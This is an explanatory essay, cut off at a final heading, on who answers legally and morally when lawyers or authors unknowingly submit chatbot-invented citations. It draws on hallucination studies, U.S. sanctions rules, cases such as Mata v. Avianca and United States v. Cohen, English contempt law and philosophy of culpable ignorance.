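# Who Answers for AI-Written Material Passed On by People Who Did Not Know Its Origin

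## How machine-written text reaches an institution through someone who does not know

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a legal brief, journal article, grant proposal or job application that reads as though a person wrote it. The person who submits the text to a court, journal, funder or employer often did not type the request and may not know that a model was used. If the text turns out to be false, or not the work of the people named on it, the institution has to decide who is responsible. Many of the rules it would apply depend on what the person submitting the text knew, so they may not cover someone who knew nothing. Lawyers, editors and legal scholars disagree about whether that is the right result.

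Institutions now regularly receive machine-written text. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of help from a language model. Much of that help may have been only polishing.

Suppose a junior lawyer has two days to draft a brief and asks a chatbot to write the argument. The chatbot's argument cites nine court decisions, two of which do not exist. The junior tidies the headings and emails the draft to a partner at the firm without mentioning the chatbot. The partner reads it, improves the opening paragraph and signs it. A week later, a judge's clerk searches for the two decisions and cannot find them.

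The junior is the originator, the person who used the AI tool and passed on its output. The partner is the intermediary, the person who presents the material to an institution, and is unwitting because they do not know that a machine produced it. The court is the receiving institution, a term that also covers any journal, funder, employer or public body that relies on the material. Chains can be longer than this. A paralegal or an outside contractor may sit between the junior and the partner, and a scientific paper may have twenty authors, only one of whom used a chatbot. If the partner used the chatbot personally, the partner is both originator and presenter, and cannot claim to have been unaware that a machine produced the material.

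### What the partner may not know

A partner who answers the clerk's question with "I didn't know" can mean several things. The partner may not have known that anyone had used a machine. Or the partner may have known that the junior used some software but mistaken a text generator for a search engine or a legal database, which is easy to do when vendors build text generation into word processors and research tools. Or the partner may have known that a chatbot wrote the draft, but not that two of the decisions were invented. A partner in this last position is not unwitting in the sense used here, despite giving the same answer.

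Knowing a text's provenance (where it came from and how someone made it) is different from knowing whether it is accurate. A law firm partner can know that a chatbot produced a text and wrongly trust the cases it cites, or know that a cited case is false and wrongly blame a careless junior for the chatbot's error.

False content and misrepresented authorship cause different harms. In the invented brief, the judge may rely on law that does not exist, and the other side pays its lawyers to search for it. If all nine decisions had been real and on point, the court would have lost very little. The brief would still have misrepresented who did the work, which might matter to a client who paid for the junior's hours or to an employer who later read the brief as a sample of the junior's writing.

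*Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) describes a consensus among academic publishers that no AI system may be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for its output, and that authors who write with AI must declare it, partly so that readers can check the text more carefully. Glynn collected 500 papers that appeared to break the declaration rule, mostly by searching for phrases that chatbots leave behind. Nearly half referred to the chatbot's last update or the cutoff date of its training data, and almost a third contained some version of "Certainly, here is". These phrases got past any co-authors, reviewers and editors the papers had. The method finds only text that somebody pasted in without reading it properly, so the collection does not show how much machine text without such phrases went unnoticed.

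### Why the false references look real

Fabricated citations are references to cases or papers that do not exist, or quotations that do not appear in their sources. Language models produce them for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the user's request.

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text until its output resembles that text. The model easily learns the form of a legal citation, because the two surnames, volume number, law report abbreviation, page and year appear in the same order again and again. But no pattern links a case to its volume and page. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example of such patternless facts. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a model that has only been pretrained will get these facts wrong at least as often as the share of them that appear only once in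 the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, one should expect false birthdays at least a fifth of the time. The volume and page of an obscure court decision are much the same kind of fact.

The proof uses an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones, which anyone can do with a model's own probabilities. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes, minus two corrections. Those corrections are small when wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where nothing in the data separates true from false, sorting fails, and so does generation, even if every sentence in the training text was correct.

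Later training could in principle teach a model to output "I don't know", but it often does not, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They asked one widely used model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Human feedback may also encourage guessing, because training on people's ratings tends to reward confident, well-formed answers over admissions of ignorance, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025).

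To measure how often language models invent references, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and prompted 26 models to supply it in full. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. The models had no web search and the prompts demanded complete references, so these rates do not apply to a lawyer using a search-enabled tool. Searching reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which invented references remained common even when models were explicitly told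 to ground the text in sources.

Among the responses that led to a real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats getting a real paper's details wrong as a separate failure from inventing a paper, and only the invented paper is a fabricated citation as defined above. Both can get past an expert who glances at the citation and recognises the first author and the journal. Invented references are also correctly formatted and suited to their context, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes them as nearly indistinguishable from genuine ones until someone looks them up.

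So the partner, with thirty years' experience, could read the brief closely and notice nothing. Searching a legal database for the nine case names would have exposed the problem in minutes, but no equally simple step would have shown that a chatbot wrote the argument. Much of the disagreement about responsibility arises because a careful intermediary can check a text's accuracy more easily than its origin.

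### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by state of mind. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021), the justices listed the four standard grades in descending order: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Two more are useful here. Conscious avoidance, also known as willful blindness, ranks just below knowledge, and courts often treat it as knowledge. Strict responsibility ranks lowest and requires no fault. The partner in the example could fall into any of these grades with respect to the fact that two of the decisions do not exist.

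| Rung | The partner who signs the brief |
|---|---|
| Intention | Knows the two decisions are inventions and files the brief in order to mislead the judge. |
| Knowledge | Knows they are inventions, has no particular wish to mislead anyone, and files because the deadline is midnight. |
| Conscious avoidance | Strongly suspects they are inventions and cancels the firm's usual citation check so as not to find out. |
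| Recklessness | Has seen chatbots invent cases, realises that nobody has checked these ones, and takes the chance. |
| Negligence | Never thinks about the risk, though a reasonably careful lawyer would have looked the cases up. |
| Strict responsibility | Looked up all nine in a reputable database that wrongly listed the two as real, and answers for the brief anyway. |

A person's state of mind is judged separately for each relevant fact. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 model criminal statute that many American states have drawn on, the prosecution must prove the required state of mind for each material element of an offence. A law partner who had no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote a brief can therefore still be reckless about whether the cases it cites are real. If the complaint is instead that the brief hid a machine's work, the relevant fact is the chatbot's involvement, and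 it is hard to see that partner as anything but innocent.

The boundary of conscious avoidance is less settled than the table suggests. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter test, under which the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and also take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A partner who thinks the cases are probably invented but doesn't ask plausibly has knowledge under the Code. Under the Court's test, not asking may not count as a deliberate step, so the partner may be only reckless. Neither test covers a partner who sincerely trusts the junior, however foolish the trust.

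A reckless person, in the Code's terms, consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have been aware of the risk but was not. Every widely reported case of invented citations makes it harder for a lawyer to claim to have been unaware of the risk, and so merely negligent. But a partner can know that chatbots invent cases without knowing that a particular draft came from one, and can then truthfully say that the risk did not seem to apply to that draft.

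Strict responsibility is the exception in criminal law. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey for the US Congress, explains that when a criminal statute does not mention state of mind, judges ordinarily presume that Congress required one. They set the presumption aside for some "public welfare" offences, depending on whether the aim is to punish wrongdoing or protect the public, how easily the defendant could have discovered the facts, and how severe the penalty is. Applied by analogy to the partner, these factors favour a low rung and a light penalty for false cases, which are easy to look up, but give much weaker support for strict responsibility for a hidden chatbot.

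### What a response is for

An institution that finds the false cases may want to do several things, and they do not all call for the same rung.

Punishment has the strictest requirement because it rests on the idea that the person deserves it. Discipline aims to prevent future harm. Under the American Bar Association's standards for sanctioning lawyers, its purpose is to protect the public and the administration of justice, and it can apply to less blameworthy conduct. The Association considers disbarment generally appropriate for a lawyer who submits a false document intending to deceive the court and does serious harm. It recommends suspension for a lawyer who knows that the document is false and does nothing, a public reprimand for one who is negligent in finding out, and a private admonition for an isolated lapse that does little or no harm. The standards have no separate category for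 recklessness. They define negligence as failing to heed a substantial risk, which seems to cover both a partner who saw the risk and one who missed it.

Federally funded health research has a higher threshold for misconduct. Under the US Department of Health and Human Services regulation *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), misconduct must be intentional, knowing or reckless. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the definition expressly excludes honest error. Recklessness means "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that this wording may cover supervisors as well as researchers. So a partner who carelessly signs a brief with invented cases risks a reprimand, while a senior scientist who is just as careless with a paper has not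 committed misconduct under this rule, even assuming that an invented reference counts as fabrication.

The opposing lawyers spent hours searching for two decisions that did not exist, and someone will pay for those hours whether or not anyone was at fault. If the partner does not, the other side's client will, and that client is at least as innocent. This is the best reason to hold someone who unknowingly passed on machine-written text responsible to a limited degree, by requiring compensation. The sum should depend on the loss, not on the partner's character. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), civil sanctions under a federal court's inherent powers must compensate and may not punish.

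The record needs correcting even if no one is at fault. The brief has to come out of the file, or the paper needs a correction, even if everyone involved behaved perfectly. Institutions are nonetheless bad at this. Glynn found that publishers had corrected only a tiny minority of the 500 papers, and in one case had issued an erratum but left the chatbot's sentence in place. Once the clerk calls to report the problem, the partner is on notice, meaning that ignorance no longer excuses inaction. A partner who was blameless when signing the brief but does nothing after the call is knowingly at fault.

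People who agree on all of this still disagree about who should answer for the text. Some hold that a presenter should be punished only if they knew of the falsehood or acted in bad faith (dishonest intent, or conduct that a court treats as equivalent). Others hold that whoever signs or presents the material is responsible for it, regardless of what they knew about its origin. Others blame the person who used the AI tool and hid that from the people relying on them. Some would shift more of the burden to the companies that make the tools and the institutions that receive the text, because they see them as best placed to prevent the harm.

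## The view that punishment requires knowledge or bad faith

People who would punish only knowledge or bad faith can accept that the partner must withdraw the brief and may owe the other side some money. But they think a partner who honestly believed the nine decisions were real made a mistake, which a court should not treat as misconduct. Federal judges in New York already work under something close to this rule when they start sanctions proceedings themselves. Two of their decisions about invented cases, nine months apart, had opposite outcomes.

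### What a lawyer certifies under Rule 11

Rule 11 covers papers that lawyers, and people representing themselves, present to a US federal court in a civil case. Presenting a paper includes signing it, filing it and later arguing from it. Anyone who presents a paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry, that they have no improper purpose, such as delay; that existing law supports their legal arguments, or that they have a serious case for changing it; that evidence supports their factual claims, or probably will; and that they have similar grounds for denying the other side's claims.

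The partner therefore certifies only an honest belief that the nine decisions exist and a reasonable effort to check. A partner who found all nine in a reputable database that wrongly listed two of them has complied, but one who looked up none of them has not, however sincere the belief. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), the first federal case about citations that a chatbot had invented, Judge Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. He saw nothing improper in a lawyer's using a reliable AI tool, and the certificate does not cover who or what wrote the text. Under Rule 11, the partner's ignorance of the chatbot matters only as an explanation for the failure to check.

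A breach does not bring a penalty by itself. Someone has to start proceedings, and in some courts the test depends on who does.

The other side can move for sanctions, but it must first send its motion to the lawyer and wait 21 days, a period American lawyers call the safe harbor. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the other side cannot file the motion. If the lawyer stands by the paper, the judge asks whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed it. This test is objective, so a lawyer's sincere belief in the paper is not a defence.

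A judge can also act alone, by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", or explain why the judge should not impose a sanction. The safe harbor does not apply in that case, so the lawyer may have had no chance to take the paper back. For that reason, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, requires subjective bad faith, which means the judge must find that the lawyer acted dishonestly, not just unreasonably.

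The bad-faith requirement decided the outcome in the Second Circuit's *Muhammad v. Walmart Stores East, L.P.* (2013). Christina Agola, an employment lawyer, told a judge that her client had clearly pleaded sex discrimination. In fact, he had ticked only disability as the ground of discrimination on the court's form. The judge called her argument frivolous, reprimanded her and fined her $7,500. The appeal judges overturned both sanctions, even though they began their opinion with a list of earlier complaints against her. The trial judge had reasoned from what any competent attorney would have done, but incompetence does not establish bad faith.

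Federal judges have two powers that do not depend on Rule 11. Section 1927 of the federal judicial code lets them charge a lawyer for the extra costs of proceedings that the lawyer multiplied "unreasonably and vexatiously". They also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their own courts. For that power, the First Circuit, the appeals court for much of New England, applies the Supreme Court's requirement that someone acted "in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly, or for oppressive reasons". The Second Circuit has said that one dishonest filing can be enough, whether or not it misled the judge.

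| Power | Whom it reaches | Fault needed in the Second Circuit | Who receives any money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the other side's motion | Lawyers, law firms and parties | Unreasonable conduct, after 21 days to withdraw | The court, or the other side for its legal fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Lawyers, law firms and parties | Bad faith, at least where the filer had no chance to withdraw | The court |
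| Section 1927 | Lawyers | Bad faith | The other side, for its extra costs |
| Inherent power | Lawyers and parties | Bad faith, shown by clear and convincing evidence | Usually the other side, as compensation |

Together these rules protect an honest lawyer in New York almost completely. If the other side moves for sanctions, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing the brief within 21 days. If the judge considers sanctions without a motion, the lawyer can avoid them by showing that the mistake was sincere. Negligence alone is enough for sanctions only when a lawyer has been put on notice that the cited cases cannot be found and refuses to withdraw them.

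### Michael Cohen's three cases

Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, went to prison after pleading guilty to tax evasion and other crimes. In November 2023 his lawyer, David M. Schwartz, filed a motion to end his supervised release early, citing three appeal decisions that did not exist. Furman (2024), in *United States v. Cohen*, explained how the citations got into the motion.

Schwartz had sent Cohen a draft, and Cohen showed it to another lawyer, E. Danya Perry. She suggested citing a few cases in which judges had ended supervision early. Cohen, who had been disbarred and had no access to a legal database, asked Google Bard for cases, taking the chatbot for a "super-charged search engine". He emailed the results to Schwartz. The emails did not mention Perry, but Schwartz assumed that she had found the cases, and because he admired her as a trial lawyer he did not look them up.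 Perry later joined the case formally, tried to verify the citations and told the court that she could not. The prosecutors had already answered the motion without noticing anything wrong.

Cohen was the originator, although he thought he was only searching. Schwartz was an unwitting intermediary. He did not know that a machine had produced the cases, that his client had sent them on his own initiative, or that they were false.

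Because Furman had ordered Schwartz to show cause, he could sanction him only if he found bad faith, and he did not. (Rule 11 applies only to civil cases, and he used it by analogy.) He called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", and said that checking them was plainly Schwartz's job. But he believed Schwartz's account, which other evidence supported. Perry's comments on the draft gave Schwartz a reason to think that the cases were hers, and Cohen did not dispute that Schwartz had thought so. The invented cases also supported the uncontested point that judges sometimes end supervision early, and Perry cited many real examples of this.

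Furman did not sanction Cohen either. The order had not warned Cohen that he might face sanctions, but Furman would not have imposed any even if it had. A client may rely on his lawyer's judgment. Furman was surprised that Cohen had mistaken Bard for a search engine, given the publicity about chatbots, but thought it would have been "downright irrational" for him to send cases he knew were fake to a lawyer who would probably look them up.

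Three invented decisions reached a federal judge, who penalised nobody, as the bad-faith view recommends. But Schwartz said that he would have researched the cases if he had known that Cohen was the source. He therefore knew that cases from some people need checking, and he deliberately chose not to check these because of whom he thought they came from. Under a test of honesty alone, that choice would not matter.

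### What Peter LoDuca knew

Steven A. Schwartz, a different man from Cohen's lawyer, wrote the brief in *Mata* for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief. Schwartz had done his research on ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", almost the same mistake that Cohen made with Bard.

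When LoDuca signed the brief on March 1, 2023, he was in much the same position as David Schwartz. He had read it for flow and grammar, but he did not look up any of the cases or ask how his colleague had found them, because they had worked together for more than 25 years. He later testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

The first warning came on March 15, when Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Steven Schwartz without reading it. In April, Castel, who had searched for the cases himself, ordered LoDuca to file copies of them. LoDuca handed the job to Schwartz and asked for more time, telling the judge that he himself was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25, LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written and that he had not seen in draft. He attached only excerpts of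 the supposed decisions and admitted that one of them could not be found. Castel called the legal analysis in another "gibberish". He found no evidence that LoDuca had asked any questions before signing.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. LoDuca's false statement was the letter about the vacation, which hid how little he had done on his own filings. Castel also treated LoDuca's original signature as bad faith, because LoDuca had made no inquiry and knew that his colleague was unfamiliar with federal law. Castel held the law firm jointly liable with the two lawyers for a $5,000 penalty, and made them write to each judge named as an author of the invented opinions.

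Conscious avoidance fits LoDuca's conduct in late April fairly well. A judge had demanded copies of the cases, and a lawyer who reads such an order and still asks nothing is either suspicious or trying not to be. It fits his conduct on March 1 poorly, because he had no reason to suspect anything then and simply trusted a colleague. If a complete failure to check can count as bad faith on its own, there is very little difference between bad faith and negligence. It is also hard to see why the same failure by David Schwartz did not count as bad faith.

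The judges were probably weighing different facts. David Schwartz had trusted a well-regarded trial lawyer on a routine point, while LoDuca had trusted a state-court lawyer on an international treaty and bankruptcy law. More importantly, David Schwartz apologised after learning of the problem from the judge's order, but LoDuca and his colleague went on defending the cases for weeks. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem after Avianca's brief or his own April orders. So a finding of bad faith may depend less on what a presenter knew when signing than on what they did after the first warning.

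### The English test for contempt

English judges can make a lawyer pay wasted costs or refer them to a regulator. Contempt of court is more serious and carries up to two years in prison. A person who puts false material before a court is in contempt only if they knew it was false or had no honest belief that it was true, which covers people who do not care either way. English judges settled the same point for civil fraud in *Derry v Peek* (1889), reasoning that someone who makes a statement without caring whether it is true cannot really believe it. Whoever alleges contempt must prove it to the criminal standard, so that the judge is sure.

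In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber represented herself before a tax tribunal, appealing against a penalty for failing to report a capital gain. She gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers like her had won, and said they came from a friend in a solicitor's office. All nine were fake, and the tribunal concluded that a system such as ChatGPT had produced them. It accepted that she did not know the cases were fake or how to check them. She lost her appeal on the real law but was not punished for submitting the false cases.

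*Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025) was a harder case. The appellants, who also had no lawyer, relied on a summary of a Court of Appeal decision that did not exist. Mr Justice Kerr decided against contempt proceedings, narrowly and with some reluctance. He doubted that any judge could be sure the appellants had known the summary was fake. The High Court applied similar reasoning later that year to a solicitor in *Al-Haroun*, who had relied on his client's research.

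Harber went unpunished because a tribunal believed her, and the Olsens because nobody could prove them wrong. The knowledge or bad faith test treats both cases alike, so a person who lies well can also escape punishment. Defenders of the test can reply that this is true of any serious penalty. Where prison is possible, doubt should favour the accused, and nobody proposes to convict people of fraud for failing to prove their innocence.

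### Can an ignorant person be to blame?

The legal tests rest on the moral idea that people do not deserve punishment for wrongs they did not know they were committing. Philosophers have worked out what this idea implies, and those implications do not closely match the Second Circuit's rule.

Holly Smith's paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen, and who would have known the danger after reading a recent issue of a medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it leaves the doctor ignorant. The treatment is the unwitting wrongful act that follows. She had no difficulty blaming the doctor for not reading the journal, but found it hard to justify any further blame for the treatment, because the doctor meant well when giving it. In the brief, the benighting act is the decision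 to skip the citation check, and the unwitting wrong is the filing. It seems to follow that a partner who skips the check and happens to file nine real cases is just as much to blame as one who files two invented ones.

Michael Zimmerman argued in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that people are to blame for a benighting act, the earlier act or omission that left them ignorant, only if they knew it was wrong or are to blame for not knowing. In the latter case, the same question arises about a still earlier act, so blame must trace back to something the person did while believing it was wrong. On this view, if the partner skipped the check because they sincerely and blamelessly believed this junior's work did not need one, the partner is not to blame for anything. Zimmerman accepted that blame is therefore much rarer than people suppose. Gideon Rosen reached a similar conclusion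 in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He held that people have duties to inform themselves, by looking, asking and reflecting, and that ignorance excuses them unless it results from a blameworthy breach of those duties.

Critics deny that responsibility requires a moment of knowing wrongdoing. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A crisis indoors distracts her and she forgets the dog. She never decides to take a risk, yet most people hold her responsible. Sher argues that she is responsible because the lapse came from her own attitudes and dispositions, and because she failed to notice what someone in her position should have noticed. William FitzPatrick argued in 2008 that ignorance is blameworthy when it comes from laziness, complacency or overconfidence that the person could reasonably have been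 expected to resist.

This dispute matters less for lawyers, because they learn early that they must check their citations. David Schwartz conceded afterwards that checking was his responsibility. If he knew this when he skipped the check, his ignorance began with a knowing breach, which meets even Zimmerman's demanding condition. If he thought Perry's reputation made the check unnecessary, he may not meet it. This question is irrelevant under the bad-faith test, which depends only on whether he was honest when he filed. The philosophical argument therefore supports a narrower excuse than the one he received. It fits Harber far better, because she had no training and did not know how to look up a case.

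### Claiming ignorance, and avoiding knowledge

If punishment depends on what people knew, they have a reason to claim they knew nothing. Ars Technica, a technology news site, reviewed 23 cases in which judges had sanctioned lawyers over AI-invented material, and reported in 2025 that the most common excuse was not having known that AI was used. Most of the lawyers who gave this excuse blamed a subordinate, and some blamed a client. Because the review covered only cases that ended in sanctions, it shows that the excuse often fails, but not how often judges believe it or how often they are right to.

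Judges can sometimes disprove a claim of ignorance from the record. Steven Schwartz said that until early May 2023 he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. Judge Castel rejected this because Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had understood from the April orders that the judge could not find the cases either, and had already failed to find one of them himself. Chat histories, emails and court orders can all provide this kind of evidence. When a partner says that a junior never mentioned a chatbot, there is usually no such evidence to check, because the claim is that no conversation took place.

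The bad-faith test may also discourage partners from asking whether a junior used AI. A partner who learns that a chatbot helped with a brief knows of a serious risk, and filing the brief without checking it would be reckless. A partner who never asks is only negligent, and in New York is therefore safe from sanctions that a judge initiates. The doctrine of conscious avoidance is meant to close this gap, but it applies only to people who already suspect something, and someone who habitually doesn't ask may never suspect anything.

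The Second Circuit heard a version of this objection when it adopted the test in *In re Pennie & Edmonds LLP*, where Newman (2003) wrote for two of the three judges. The law firm Pennie & Edmonds had taken over a pasta-sauce company's defence in a trademark case after the company had relied on a label and an invoice, supposedly from 1993, that turned out to be fraudulent. The firm's lawyers questioned the client, who offered an innocent explanation. They also contacted the printer's lawyer, who said the printer would deny doing any work for the company in the relevant period. They questioned the client again, he stood by his explanation, and they filed his affidavit. The trial judge accepted that the lawyers had acted in good faith but sanctioned them, finding that no reasonable lawyer could have believed the client. The appeal judges cancelled the sanction.

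Judge Stefan Underhill, dissenting, predicted that the majority's rule would encourage lawyers to investigate less thoroughly so that they could claim ignorance and good faith. The firm's conduct gives his point some force, since much of the evidence against the firm came from the questions it had asked. Under an objective test, failing to ask is itself a breach, so a lawyer gains nothing by staying uninformed.

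### Whether to drop the bad-faith test

From 1938, Rule 11 required bad faith, and judges rarely imposed sanctions. In 1983 the rule's drafters replaced bad faith with a reasonableness standard. Lawyers complained that the harsher rule deterred them from making novel arguments, and in 1993 the drafters added the safe harbor. In a note to that change, they wrote that judges would ordinarily issue show-cause orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

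The federal appeals courts disagree about what conduct justifies punishing a lawyer when the judge starts the proceedings, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Harboring No Hallucinations*. Most ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, whoever starts the proceedings. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct comparable to contempt, and only the Second Circuit has expressly gone further and required bad faith. Judges start nearly all proceedings over invented citations, so the outcome can depend on the lawyer's location. In 2025 a federal judge in California fined a lawyer who had trusted the AI tool of a well-known legal database, and wrote that good-faith use of such a tool "is no excuse".

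Jessica Gunder, a law professor, argued in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024) that the rule would seldom apply to invented cases, because it does not cover disputes over the exchange of evidence, its safe harbor lets offenders withdraw their filings, and its drafters told judges to use show-cause orders sparingly. She expected sanctions only for lawyers who knew that their statements were false or ignored obvious facts. Judges have been harsher than she predicted, imposing Rule 11 sanctions in most of the 50 federal cases that Rodriguez collected. Even under the bad-faith test, judges in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Benjamin v. Costco*, *Ramirez v. Humala* and *Kaur v. Desso*, all in 2025.

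Rodriguez still wants the drafters to write an objective test for every case into the rule. He relies on Underhill's reading, in which the part of Rule 11 that defines a breach mentions only reasonable inquiry, and the part that separates motions from show-cause orders deals with procedure. On that reading, the remark about contempt was a prediction about which cases judges would pursue. Rodriguez also argues that penalties deter best when they are certain, and that *Cohen* has made them less certain by creating a good-faith defence. There is some evidence of this. In *Hall v. Academy Charter School* (2025), a New York judge compared a lawyer who had cited three nonexistent cases to David Schwartz and imposed no fine. A judge in Virginia, where Second Circuit decisions are not binding, also found *Cohen* instructive and declined to impose sanctions.

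Defenders of this view reply that it is unfair for a judge to start the proceedings and then impose the sanction, because the judge is then accuser, fact-finder and sentencer at once, as the Second Circuit noted in *Muhammad*. Newman argued in *Pennie* that the lawyer in such proceedings has no safe harbor and may have had no chance to withdraw the paper. If an honest but unreasonable belief were enough for a penalty, cautious lawyers would hold back evidence they sincerely thought plausible, and juries would never see it. Newman preferred to let doubtful evidence in and rely on cross-examination to expose it.

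This is a good argument about doubtful evidence, but it is much weaker for invented cases. Careful lawyers can disagree about whether a witness is lying, but not about whether a decision exists. A lawyer who fears sanctions will look the decision up, and if it cannot be found, the court loses nothing when the lawyer leaves it out.

The other half of Newman's argument, that people should have a chance to correct an honest error, still holds, but it may not require a bad-faith test. *Pennie* concerned a sanction imposed after the case had been decided, when it was too late to withdraw anything. Newman expressly left open what standard should apply when the judge acts early enough for the lawyer to correct the paper. Many orders about invented cases are issued at that stage. Cohen's motion was still undecided when Furman issued his order, and David Schwartz said he would have withdrawn the citations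 at once if given the opportunity. Furman applied the bad-faith test without discussing whether the case fell under the question Newman had left open.

An objective test combined with a real chance to withdraw would answer Underhill's objection and most of Newman's. Rodriguez would also abolish the safe harbor for AI-invented material, so that opponents report it immediately and can recover what they spent exposing it. Opponents have a strong claim to their costs, which the rule now provides only when they make a successful motion. But under his proposal, a court could punish a lawyer in David Schwartz's position for an honest error he was ready to correct the day he heard about it. Making such a lawyer pay the other side's costs would be easier to justify than fining him.

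## The view that whoever signs must answer

David Schwartz escaped a penalty in *Cohen* because he honestly thought that Perry, a lawyer he admired, had found the cases. People who hold signers responsible think this belief was irrelevant. By signing the motion, he assured the judge that the law supported it, though he knew he had not looked up the citations. That assurance was equally worthless whether they came from Perry, Cohen or a chatbot.

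The best argument for this view is that unwitting intermediaries always know whether they checked a text, even though they do not know where it came from and may not know that it is false. Signers who skip the check give an assurance they have no basis for, and they can realise that without knowing anything about chatbots.

Judges also have a practical reason to want one person to answer for a brief. It carries one signature, but perhaps half a dozen people worked on it, and judges cannot question them one by one. If the signer could pass responsibility to a junior lawyer, and the junior to a paralegal, a firm would become harder to hold responsible as more people handled its drafts.

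Some US judges now warn lawyers in advance that whoever signs a paper is responsible for its contents. Judge Warren does so in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of New York's *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research*, where he compares unverified AI output to "any other shoddy research method." A federal judge in Texas reminded lawyers that the signer is fully responsible whether or not AI drafted the paper, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*.

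### What a signature meant before chatbots

The U.S. Supreme Court developed most of this reasoning around 1990, under the 1983 version of Rule 11. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the lawyer LeFlore had signed papers alleging a forgery that he had not properly investigated. The trial judge divided a $100,000 sanction between LeFlore and his law firm. The justices cancelled the firm's half because the rule then applied only to the person who signed. Justice Scalia wrote that the rule's purpose was to impress on signers their "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A signer could not rely on a trusted subordinate or partner to decide whether a paper was sound.

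The result favored law firms, since the firm that had profited from the case paid nothing. In 1993 the drafters changed the rule, and a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional. The change did not affect Scalia's description of the signer's own duty.

*Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991) extended the duty to clients who sign. Business Guides planted false entries in its trade directories so that it could prove when a competitor had copied them. It asked a judge for an urgent order against Chromatic, listing ten planted errors that it said appeared in Chromatic's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses concerned and found that nine of the ten entries were accurate. Business Guides argued that a client with a lawyer should face sanctions only for bad faith, but five of the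 nine justices required a reasonable inquiry. Justice O'Connor wrote that signing a paper "denotes merit". Business Guides could have made the clerk's calls before signing, just as someone who signs a filing that cites an invented case could have spent a few minutes searching for it.

The rule's drafters were less absolute than Scalia. Their note to the 1983 version listed circumstances that affect how much inquiry is reasonable, including whether the signer had depended on another lawyer who passed the case on. That describes David Schwartz fairly well, and also many lawyers who sign briefs that colleagues in other states wrote.

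Part of the difficulty is that "nondelegable" has two meanings. It can mean that signers must do the checking themselves, so a partner who asks a paralegal to look up nine case names has broken the rule even if all nine cases are real. It can also mean that signers may have someone else check but are responsible if that person makes a mistake. The second meaning is easier to defend, at least for checking whether a case exists, because it makes no difference who searches the database. Whether a real case supports the argument is a legal judgment, so Scalia's insistence on the signer's own judgment makes more sense there.

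In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief and attributed the unverified citations to a paralegal's review. Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied that a lawyer cannot meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Both meanings support that conclusion, because the paralegal's review had failed.

### A solicitor who trusted his client

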